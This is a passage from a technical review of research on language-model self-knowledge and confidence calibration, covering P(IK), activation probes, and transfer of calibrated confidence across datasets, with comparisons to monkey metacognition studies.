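GPT-3's numbers were somewhat higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If they had been unrelated to correctness, the calibration error of 19.0 on Multiply-divide would have added at least 0.19², or 3.6 points, to the 14.6, giving a score of at least 18.2. The actual score was 15.5. Some of the signal therefore transferred, but the numbers were poorly calibrated on the new questions.

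The scale failed more badly when Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on Multiply-divide and tested it on Multi-answer. The squared error of its stated confidence was 36.3, worse than the 25 that always answering 50 percent would give on any task. The training set had hardly any confidence levels above 50 percent, but most Multi-answer tasks needed them. Lin and colleagues also suspect that GPT-3 would write only the exact percentages it had seen in training.

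### The check on surface features

GPT-3 might have learned only a rule such as "state low confidence when the numbers are long". To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the Add-subtract set. It used three features they knew predicted difficulty for GPT-3: the number of digits, the operator, and the format of the numbers. It did worse than the confidence GPT-3 stated in words on both test sets, and they conclude that such rules cannot fully explain the result.

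On Multi-answer the difference in squared error was small, 29.7 against 29.0, though GPT-3's stated numbers did much better than either. The comparison also gave GPT-3 an advantage, because the training set had no multiplication or division and the regression could not learn how hard those operators are. GPT-3 could have learned from ordinary text that people find multiplication harder than addition. That would be a better rule than the regression's but still rest on a public cue.

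A more basic problem is that every question of a type had the same training label, so training never rewarded GPT-3 for telling a right answer from a wrong one within a type. In one example GPT-3 correctly rounds 57,368 to 57,400, but the label is 19 percent because it usually failed on questions of that type. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces some labels of this kind. Brown's monkeys are a close parallel, since they declined more of the hard circles but were no more accurate on chosen tests within a level of difficulty.

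Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its own uncertainty and that fine-tuning only taught it to express them. They also tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning, including 50 random training examples in its prompt with each question. Its confidence was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning, even though 50 examples cover only a small part of the possible questions. This is good evidence that GPT-3 did not learn the features from fine-tuning. But the result would be the same if the features reflected how hard a question is for anyone, rather than GPT-3's own uncertainty.

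### How P(IK) is trained

Kadavath and colleagues instead gave each question its own label. They used four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. These models had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

They began with P(True). The largest model separated its right answers from its wrong ones even without examples, but its probabilities were badly calibrated. Adding examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration and had much less effect on the AUROC, which measures that separation. The examples came from the task being tested, so this was not a test of transfer.

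P(IK), which the model gives before it answers, took four steps to train.

1. The team put the same trivia question to the model 30 times, with random sampling so that the answers could differ.
2. They compared each answer with the known one and counted how many were right.
3. They made 30 training examples out of the question alone, without any answer. Each right answer gave a copy with the label "I know", and each wrong answer gave one with the label "I don't know".
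4. They added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model so that this output, read at the last token of the question, predicted the label.

If k of the 30 answers were right and the output is p, the training penalty for the question is −k ln p − (30 − k) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p = k/30. A model that answers a question correctly 20 times out of 30 should therefore learn to give that question a P(IK) of about 0.67.

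Like a monkey betting before a test, the model gives P(IK) before it answers, so P(IK) cannot depend on how the answer is worded or how hesitant it sounds. But P(IK) counts correct guesses as well as answers the model knows. Kadavath and colleagues give an example, credited to Owain Evans, in which the model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. About three-quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that guessed at random would have a P(IK) of about 0.75.

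The team also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage. They had hoped this would transfer better when the prompt contained examples, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the extra output. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) later trained a simpler predictor on open models, and they note in *No Answer Needed* that Kadavath and colleagues released no code for theirs.

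### From trivia to other tasks

The trivia questions came from a public collection called TriviaQA. Kadavath and colleagues trained one set of predictors on these questions only and tested them on four other tasks:

- LAMBADA, in which the model reads a short passage and supplies a missing word at the end;
- arithmetic, from sums of single digits to products of three-digit numbers;
- writing short functions in the programming language Python, which automatic tests then check;
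- GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems told as short stories.

They trained a second set of predictors on every task except GSM8K. The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model. The Brier score is the same squared error used in the study of GPT-3, written as a fraction, so a predictor that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on all but GSM8K | Brier, trained on all but GSM8K |
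|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The AUROC was above 0.5 on every new task, so some ranking ability always transferred. Compared with a predictor trained on the task itself, the predictor trained only on trivia kept about 88 percent of the advantage over guessing on arithmetic, 49 percent on Python functions and 30 percent on LAMBADA. Kadavath and colleagues call this partial generalization.

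Arithmetic had the best transfer, but it is also the task whose difficulty is easiest to see. For example, 622 × 363 − 596 is clearly harder than 4 + 9. A predictor that had learned from trivia to give lower scores to questions that look hard could have ranked the arithmetic questions well. Calibration on arithmetic was still poor. The AUROC of 0.928 was higher than on trivia, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.194 against 0.151. This is close to a pure failure of the threshold, since the questions were mostly in the right order but the probabilities were wrong. On most new tasks, the models were underconfident.

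On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, including those the model could answer. A model that knew half the answers and gave every question a P(IK) of 0.1 would have a Brier score of 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41, close to the actual 0.431 and far worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 0.5. A system that declined whenever P(IK) was below 0.5 would have skipped almost the whole task, like the two monkeys that declined every brightness trial they could. Lowering the threshold would have helped only a little, because P(IK) had also lost most of its ability to rank questions the model could answer above those it could not (AUROC 0.606).

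Training on LAMBADA itself raised the AUROC to 0.853, so the model had the information needed to predict its success, but training on trivia had not taught it to use that information for passages. The other gains in the right-hand columns also come from practice on the task, not from transfer.

The exception is GSM8K, which neither set of predictors was trained on. Its AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.752 when the training covered four tasks instead of one. Brown's monkeys also transferred their response better after practising it on several tasks. The reason is uncertain in both cases. The model may have learned a more general signal, or it may have benefited from practising arithmetic, which the word problems require. The predictor trained on trivia was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, while the one trained on four tasks was overconfident. The Brier scores for this task make the predictors look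 better than they are, because the model failed most of the problems and a low P(IK) was usually correct.

After training on trivia alone, larger models generally transferred better to LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python functions, with higher AUROC and better calibration. But they also answered more of the questions correctly, and AUROC depends on how hard a task is for the subject, so the trend mixes better self-prediction with better performance. The team tested only the largest model on GSM8K, so the trend there is unknown.

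### Source documents and hints

Kadavath and colleagues tested whether adding useful text to the prompt would change P(IK), although they had trained the predictor on questions alone. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18 percent. It rose to 78 percent when they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across the trivia questions, a relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

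For the maths problems, they added part or all of a worked solution. P(IK) generally rose with the amount of the solution shown, and more consistently in the predictor trained on four tasks. They also tried incorrect solutions and solutions to other problems. Incorrect solutions still raised P(IK), but less than correct ones. Solutions to other problems lowered it, which shows that extra text alone does not raise P(IK). The trivia test lacked this control because it only compared each question with and without a relevant article.

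These tests resemble those in which Hampton and Templer changed how well a monkey could remember. In both, the question stays the same while the chance of success changes, and the signal moves in the right direction. But anyone reading the model's prompt could also see that an article contains the answer, so the cue is public.

The effect of the articles makes the LAMBADA result more puzzling. In one LAMBADA passage that Kadavath and colleagues print, the missing word is "Gloria", a name that appears a few lines earlier. The prompt contains the answer, as a Wikipedia article does, yet P(IK) stayed low on the task. Perhaps useful text raised P(IK) only when the question after it still looked like trivia.

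### Own knowledge or general difficulty

Kadavath and colleagues recognized that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general, rather than whether a particular model can answer it. So they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design. One had trained on four repetitions of a high-quality collection of text, the other on a single copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They trained a P(IK) predictor for each model on its own trivia results, then looked at the test questions that only one of the models answered correctly.

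On the 650 questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. General difficulty alone cannot explain this pattern, because both models would then have scored the same set of questions higher. But the gaps are only 0.05 to 0.07, and each model's average was below one half even on the questions that only it got right. These questions were probably at the edge of what either model knew, where prediction is hardest.

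The crossed pattern still does not show that the models used a private signal. A's predictor was trained on A's record, so it could have learned which topics A did well or badly on, as could an outsider with the same record. A second experiment therefore gave both models the same record to learn from. In predicting A's success, the predictor built from A had an AUROC of 0.8633 and the one built from B had 0.8631. In predicting B's success, the predictor built from B did better, with 0.8717 against 0.8460.

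Model B predicted model A as well as A predicted itself. If each model had useful private access to its own knowledge, each should have predicted itself better than the other model did. B did, but that may partly be because B was the better predictor overall. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging", which is generous for this experiment, since the advantage appeared in only one of the two comparisons.

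Later teams returned to both comparisons with newer models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two models of about 70 billion parameters to predict from the question alone whether each of the two would answer correctly. Neither had a noticeable advantage in predicting its own correctness. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that when models disagreed on a question, a model's own internal states gave a modest advantage in predicting its correctness on factual questions and none on mathematics.

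## Reading confidence from a model's internal states, 2023 to 2026

Kadavath and colleagues obtained P(IK) by retraining a whole model, which may have taught it something new about its own abilities. A probe avoids that problem because it leaves the model unchanged. It is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a model computes while it reads or writes. If a probe can separate the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong, the information was already in the model. Training a probe requires access to these numbers, so the studies below used open models, mostly with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

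A probe is more like an electrode in a monkey's brain than like the monkey's bet, because the researcher reads the signal and the model may never use it. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one their probe rated most likely to be right. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of trivia questions that the model usually got wrong, which shows that its activations held information that could have picked out the right answer.

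### How to build a probe

A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its activations. Cencerrado and colleagues trained one of the simplest kinds of probe on these activations in four steps.

1. They gave a model thousands of trivia questions and stored the activations of one layer at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything.
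2. They let the model answer and marked each answer right or wrong.
3. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right, and separately for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages, w, is a direction in the space of activations.
4. They scored each new question by how far its activations h lie along that direction. If m is the midpoint between the two averages, the score is (h − m)·w / |w|.

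Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, which averaged (5, 4) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. Then w is (4, 3), its length is 5, and m is (3, 2.5). A new question with activations (4, 3) scores (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 5 = 1.1, which puts it on the side of the right answers.

This score can be judged by AUROC but not by calibration, because it is not a probability. Other teams fit a logistic regression that turns the activations into a probability, so they can use both measures.

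How well a probe predicts success depends on which layer and token it reads. Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers predicted success poorly and that performance levelled off around the middle of the network. The choice of token also determines whether the probe resembles a bet made before the test or after it. Orgad and colleagues got the best results from the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model answering trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the end of the response and 0.85 at the answer.

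### Measuring transfer with a grid of datasets

To measure transfer, researchers train a separate probe on each of several question sets and test every probe on every set. The results form a grid with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Cells on the diagonal show how well a probe works on new questions from its own set, and the other cells show how well it works on a different set.

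A transferred probe needs to be compared with two baselines. The first is a probe trained on the new task itself, which shows how much usable information the activations hold there. If that probe also fails, the transferred probe's failure is not evidence of poor transfer. The second is a signal that needs no training, such as the probability the model gives to its own answer. The transferred probe adds nothing on the new task unless it outperforms this signal.

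Near transfer here means transfer to other questions that require the same skill, such as from general trivia to the birth years of famous people. Far transfer means transfer to a different skill, such as from trivia to mathematics.

### The question in 2024: one signal or several

By 2024 some researchers, including Marks and Tegmark in 2023, had argued that models represent truth in one universal way. Orgad and colleagues tested this with four models and ten datasets, which covered factual questions, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and judging film reviews, among other tasks.

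Most cells of the grid were above 0.5, which seemed to support a universal signal. But Orgad and colleagues scored the probes generously, counting an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, reasoning that a probe that ranks answers backwards still carries information. Someone using the probe on a new task without graded answers would not know to reverse its ranking.

They then subtracted the AUROC that the model's own output probabilities achieved, and most of the transfer disappeared. The remaining transfer was mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two sets of common-sense problems. They concluded that models have many "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness.

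The subtraction shows that the probes carried over little beyond the output probabilities. Models may still have a common signal, because the output probabilities also come from the internal states and could be that signal. They were a poor candidate here, since they predicted errors much less well on some tasks than on others. For one model, the best measure based on them had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics, but only 0.53 on Winobias, a test of whom a pronoun refers to. A probe trained on Winobias reached 0.92, so the model's activations contained much information about errors that the output probabilities missed.

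In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of whether an answer was correct. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give an entropy of 0, while five for Paris, three for Rome and two for Naples give 1.03. The probes predicted from one set of activations whether this entropy was high or low, and the team used the predictions to detect wrong answers.

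The entropy probes and ordinary correctness probes did about equally well on the datasets used in training. On datasets left out of training, the entropy probes had a higher AUROC for every model, by 2 to 11 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy may be easier to read from activations because it is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on the outside world and on noisy grading. Alternatively, correctness probes may learn which topics in the training set the model is good at, which doesn't help on datasets with other topics.

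All four of their datasets consisted of factual questions, so this is evidence about near transfer. A small test suggests that the probes tracked the model's state. When the team put a passage containing the answer before each trivia question, one model's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent and the probe's estimate of uncertainty dropped, although the probe's training data included no such passages. Likewise, P(IK) rose when Kadavath and colleagues added a relevant article.

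Entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats every time, because identical answers have an entropy of zero. Orgad and colleagues found that ordinary probes also struggle with these errors. Their probes identified questions on which a model gave many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept repeating one wrong answer. Probes may therefore detect how much a model's answers vary more easily than whether they are true.

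Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, argued that activations from an unchanged model are not enough to estimate its uncertainty well. Tuning models on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat the baseline methods, and they found that good performance required training through the model's own features. They also found that many models could estimate the uncertainty of other models as well as their own. This makes such estimators more useful, but weakens the case that they read information available only to the model itself.

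### Question-only probes on facts and arithmetic

Using six models, Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA, the trivia collection that Kadavath and colleagues had used, and tested them on five other datasets. Three were factual: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The fourth had simple sums such as 5 plus 2, and the fifth was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

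For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of each question's text, made by a separate model. This classifier stands in for an outside observer who has the question and the model's record but cannot see the model's internal states. On trivia it beat the probe for five of the six models. It generally did worse than the probe on the other factual sets and on simple arithmetic. On GSM8K it did slightly better, but both were close to guessing. Averaged over the models, its AUROC was 0.68 on cities, against 0.84 for the probe, and 0.44 on simple arithmetic, against 0.83. The classifier had apparently learned which kinds of trivia question the models get wrong, which did not help it with arithmetic.

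The result is good evidence that the probe's signal is less tied to the wording and topics of its training set, but weaker evidence that the signal is private. Among the birth years that one model got right, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, and anyone could guess that a model knows those. Fame is a public cue that carries over from one set of factual questions to another.

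Some of the models occasionally wrote "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer. The probe scored these questions near the bottom of its scale, below the ones the models tried and got wrong. The direction learned from trivia therefore predicts when a model will decline without being told to, but this correlation does not show that the direction causes the refusal.

On GSM8K, the trivia direction had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 for every model, hardly better than guessing. The activations did contain relevant information, since probes trained on each dataset did reasonably well on that same dataset, but the trivia direction did not capture it. The AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance however many trivia questions the team used for training. On factual datasets, 160 training questions already gave solid performance, and 2,560 matched the full set of 48,540.

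Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that checking recall and checking mathematical reasoning may rely on different mechanisms. But the trivia probe also worked well on simple arithmetic, which complicates this explanation. P(IK) showed the same pattern when trained on trivia. The relevant difference may therefore be between questions that a model answers in one step and those that need several. It may also matter that the difficulty of a sum is easier to see than that of a story problem.

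### Calibration on new datasets in 2026

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, ran the most complete grid of tests with calibrated probes. They sampled 100 answers to each test question and used the Brier score to compare the probe's confidence with the share of answers that were correct. The grid covered three models and seven datasets, of which two contained factual questions, three mathematics and two general exams.

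They conclude that probes generalize reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently to other domains. On GSM8K, for example, probes trained on TriviaQA had Brier scores of 0.138 for Olmo, 0.241 for Qwen and 0.027 for gpt-oss, while probes trained on GSM8K scored between 0.029 and 0.038. The trivia probe did slightly better than the GSM8K probe for gpt-oss, but that model answers 96 percent of GSM8K correctly, so any probe that gives high confidence to nearly every answer will score well.

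The same difficulty affects the good results within mathematics. The three models got between 83 and 96 percent right on both GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Yang and colleagues also report the score of random forecasts, which allows a rough estimate of how a constant forecast would have done. Predicting Olmo's GSM8K accuracy for every MATH question would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, and the probe transferred from GSM8K scored 0.0496. For Qwen, the constant forecast would have scored about 0.10 and the probe scored 0.068, so Qwen's probe did carry over some information about which problems were hard.

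Near transfer could also fail badly. The models answered only 2 to 4 percent of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly. Probes trained on SimpleQA scored between 0.33 and 0.57 on TriviaQA, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent could not score worse than 0.25. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored between 0.04 and 0.09 on SimpleQA. A probe trained on questions where almost every answer is wrong learns to give low confidence, which is too low for an easier set even if the probe still ranks the answers well. Brown's monkeys that declined every brightness trial showed the same threshold failure.

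Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, used nine datasets covering factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. Probes that read activations after the answer predict correctness better than probes that read them before it. Kale therefore trained one probe on the later activations and a second to reproduce the first probe's output from the earlier ones. Averaged over five models, the AUROC on factual questions was 0.696 for an ordinary probe on the earlier activations, 0.731 for the second probe and 0.756 for the probe on the later activations.

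With 500 training examples, the new probes were better calibrated than ordinary ones on other datasets in the same domain, for all five models. The advantage disappeared on datasets from other domains, where the new probes had the lower ECE at only three of the seven training set sizes Kale tried, from 25 to 500 examples. Kale calls this a negative result and concludes that the activations do not appear to form a universal confidence representation.

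The size of the errors suggests a narrower conclusion, that the probes' confidence was at least badly scaled. The ECE between domains was between 0.55 and 0.63 for both methods. Kale had chosen the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65 percent of a set, so forecasting 50 percent for every question would give an ECE of at most 0.15. Even when transferred within a domain, the probes averaged 0.27. They often gave high confidence to wrong forecasts. Kale gives no AUROC for transfer between domains, so the probes may still have ranked some answers correctly.

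*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates an assistant's confidence by training on questions without correctness labels. Developers train a base model to predict text and then train it further to act as an assistant, which tends to make it overconfident. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the assistant's final activations to those that the base model produces for the same text. They passed the map's output through the base model's output layer and averaged the probabilities of the words in the assistant's answer.

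They tested the map on four sets of factual questions and compared it with temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities using a single number fitted to graded answers. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, BaseCal's expected calibration error (ECE) was on average 0.0005 lower on new datasets than on the training dataset, while the ECE of temperature scaling was 0.0886 higher.

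BaseCal's calibration was more stable across datasets, but temperature scaling was probably still better calibrated on new ones. When the training and test datasets were the same, BaseCal had an average ECE of 0.20 and temperature scaling had 0.06. On new datasets, temperature scaling's ECE would rise to about 0.15, or about 0.18 if the reported average includes the cases where the training and test datasets are the same. BaseCal's stability makes sense because its map learns how two versions of a model differ, not how often the model is right on a given dataset. Tan and colleagues did not test complex reasoning, so it is unknown whether the map would still work in far transfer.

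### Near and far transfer compared

The table gives average scores from the four recent studies. Each row uses its own measure, so scores can be compared only within a row. For the Brier scores, the figure in brackets is the score of a probe trained on the test set.

| Study and training data | Measure | Same dataset | Near transfer | Far transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cencerrado and colleagues, trivia, six models | AUROC, higher is better | 0.78 | Cities 0.84; birth years 0.75; Olympic medals 0.66 | Simple arithmetic 0.83; GSM8K 0.56 |
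| Yang and colleagues, TriviaQA, three models | Brier, lower is better | 0.110 | SimpleQA 0.063 (0.023) | GSM8K 0.135 (0.034) |
| Yang and colleagues, GSM8K, three models | Brier, lower is better | 0.034 | MATH 0.052 (0.035) | TriviaQA 0.255 (0.110) |
| Kale, 500 examples, five models | ECE, lower is better | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Tan and colleagues, questions without grades, one model | ECE, lower is better | 0.20 | 0.20 | Not tested |

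Far transfer was worse than near transfer wherever a team tested both, except on simple arithmetic. The first row measures only ranking, but the others mix ranking with scale, and much of the loss they show could come from a change in how often the model is right.

### Why far transfer fails

The failures have two plausible explanations. Models may have no common confidence signal, with different activations tracking success at recall and success at reasoning. Or they may have a common signal that the probe largely missed, because features specific to the training data, such as a topic the model knows well, separated right from wrong answers more easily.

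Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions they learned from the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). This could mean that the signals are separate, but it is also compatible with a shared signal. Suppose the direction learned from each dataset is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a dataset-specific part of length 3, with the specific parts at right angles to the shared part and to one another. The cosine of the angle between two such directions is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, so they are almost orthogonal even though both contain the same signal.

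More varied training data should have different effects under the two readings. If there is a common signal, a probe trained on more kinds of task should get better even at kinds it was not trained on. In this example, averaging the directions from k datasets keeps the common part whole and shrinks the dataset-specific part to 3/√k. The cosine between the average and the common signal is then 1 / √(1 + 9/k), which is 0.32 for one dataset, 0.55 for four and 0.71 for nine. If there is no common signal, a mixed probe can improve only on the kinds of task in the mixture, and may do worse on each than a probe trained on that kind alone, because one direction has to work for all of them. Adding more questions of the same kind should not help far transfer under either reading, so the flat results on GSM8K do not decide between them.

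For near transfer, the evidence favours a signal shared across tasks that probes trained on narrow data miss. Cencerrado and colleagues found that the direction learned from TriviaQA, their most varied dataset, transferred best overall. The gains Kossen and colleagues got from training on entropy also support this view, since their labels did not reward a probe for learning which topics the model gets right.

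The evidence for far transfer is mixed. Yang and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together and compared them with probes trained on either set alone. On MATH, the combined probe did worse than the GSM8K probe for all three models, as one would expect if a single direction had to compromise between two signals. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, it beat both single-set probes for all three models. The two sets of general exams are the most relevant test, because neither training set came from that domain. There the combined probe beat both single-set probes in three of six comparisons and lost to both in the other three.

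Two datasets provide little variety, so this is a weak test for a common signal. P(IK) also improved on GSM8K after more varied training, but that evidence is no clearer because the training included arithmetic. A better test would train probes on one, two, four and eight kinds of task, with the same total number of questions, and always test them on a kind left out of training. It should report AUROC, so that badly scaled confidence scores are not mistaken for a missing signal, and compare each probe with the model's output probabilities. If AUROC on the left-out tasks rose steadily with the number of kinds used in training, that would be strong evidence of a common signal, while no change would be evidence of separate signals.

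A model may have more than one confidence signal even when the task stays the same. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes one pathway that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer and another that draws on evidence in the answer alone. The probe used by Cencerrado and colleagues reads only the question, so it cannot use evidence from an answer the model has not yet written. Its failure on story problems therefore leaves open whether a signal read after the answer would transfer better.

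A confidence response could work on every task even if the signals behind it differ between tasks, as the waiting bets of Cai and colleagues' monkeys suggest. A language model could have different internal signs of success for trivia and for mathematics and still learn to turn both into one number. A linear probe fitted only to trivia cannot learn that conversion, but the model itself might learn it if trained on many tasks.

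## Training models to report confidence and testing them on new tasks, 2025 to 2026

Most users cannot probe a model's internal states and see only the confidence it writes out. Several teams have therefore trained models to state their confidence more accurately, or trained a second system to state it for them, and then tested the results on subjects left out of training.

### Stated confidence without special training

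ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, measured where the untrained ability stood. They put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, three times each, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. All three companies have since released newer models. A quarter of the questions were spatial puzzles and a quarter were precise calculations. Another quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

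The main measure was the Brier score, on which lower is better. A subject that guesses among four options and always says "25 percent" scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The comparison is unfair to the models because a subject that always states its own accuracy p scores p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. A model that is right two times in three therefore has a harder forecasting task than a pure guesser. The last column of the table gives p(1 − p) for each subject.

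| Subject | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

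Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser but better than a constant forecast, so its confidence carried some information. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Opus 4.6 improved on a constant forecast by twice as much. More of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score came from answering correctly more often.

Some of this skill needs no self-knowledge, because anyone can see that a question about a kiosk in Madrid is harder than a calculation. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 88 percent of the mathematics right, 92 percent of the spatial puzzles, 56 percent of the book questions and 28 percent of the unknowable ones. Stating those four figures, and nothing finer, would have earned a Brier score of about 0.157. That is roughly half of the volunteer's improvement over a constant forecast. (The four figures average 66 percent and not the reported 70.5,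 so the estimate is rough.)

ffrench-Constant and colleagues give no AUROC. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports one for two models on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model, with ECEs of 0.029 and 0.048. These are excellent scores, but the DeepSeek model made only nine errors, so its AUROC depends on how it rated nine answers.

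Most of the training experiments below used much smaller models, whose confidence was often close to useless before training. The same training may therefore improve a frontier model less.

### Three subjects for training, three for testing

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on two kinds of judgment. In one, the model answers a question and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. In the other, it is given two questions and picks the one it is more likely to get right.

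1. The team sampled ten answers to each question and noted the most common answer and the share of the ten that agreed with it.
2. For each level of agreement, they calculated how often the most common answer was right across the whole dataset.
3. They trained the model to write its most common answer followed by that accuracy figure, with a little random noise added.
4. For the choice between questions, they paired questions with different levels of agreement and trained the model to name the one with more.

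On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, answers with eight out of ten agreement might be correct only 35 percent of the time. The model would then learn to write a confidence of about 0.35 after such an answer. These labels varied from question to question, whereas Lin and colleagues had given every question of a type the same label.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. The team held out TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (clinical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). The table gives AUROC and then ECE for GPT-4.1-mini when it rated single answers.

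| Test set | Untrained | Trained to rate | Trained to choose | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (in training) | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.04 | | |
| GSM8K (in training) | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.06 | | |
| TriviaQA (in training) | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.86 / 0.08 | | |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
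| LegalBench (new) | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Simply lowering every confidence rating would have removed most of the untrained model's ECE on the training subjects, so the large falls after training are less impressive than they look. The untrained model rated nearly everything between 0.85 and 0.95, so an ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K means that it was right on at most about one question in five. It had to answer with only a number, and the team had removed some of the questions on which its answers always agreed, which were mostly easy.

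On the new subjects, training models to rate their confidence raised the AUROC by 0.05 on average, about a third of the gain on the training subjects. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain reflects better resolution. The average level of confidence transferred less reliably. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose while the ECE nearly doubled. *CALIBER* (2026) also describes how a method that improves only one of these measures can make the other worse.

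A further experiment suggests why ranking and calibration transferred differently. Steyvers and colleagues trained another version of the model on the raw agreement figures, without converting them to accuracy. Its AUROC on the training subjects was about the same, but its ECE was 0.27 higher, so agreement was enough to rank answers, but calibration depended on the conversion. The conversion varies by dataset, because eight matching answers out of ten imply a different accuracy in trivia than in law, so there is no reason to expect it to fit a new subject.

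Steyvers and colleagues did not compare their models with a predictor that uses only the question. Such a predictor could have had some success on LegalBench, since the test drew on 25 legal tasks that probably differ in difficulty.

### Rating an answer and choosing between questions

The team also tested transfer between the two kinds of judgment, and it failed in both directions. GPT-4.1-mini trained only to choose between questions did not get better at rating single answers. On the three new subjects, its average AUROC fell by 0.02 and its ECE did not change. The ECE result is unsurprising, because a model trained only to choose has never had a number as a target. But AUROC does not depend on the scale of the ratings, so this does not explain why it also failed to improve.

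Steyvers and colleagues also tested transfer in the other direction, from rating confidence to choosing between questions. They scored the choices by whether the model picked the question with more agreement among its sampled answers, and by whether it picked the one it got right. Training to rate changed these scores by −0.02 and 0.00, respectively. They conclude that models learn the two judgments as "distinct metacognitive routines" and not as two expressions of one signal.

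The model also makes the two judgments at different times. It rates an answer after writing it, but chooses between questions before answering either. The failure may therefore reflect the difference between judging an answer already given and judging one not yet given, which was also an obstacle for one of Morgan's two monkeys. Asking the model to rate single questions before answering them would separate the effect of timing from the effect of the judgment's form.

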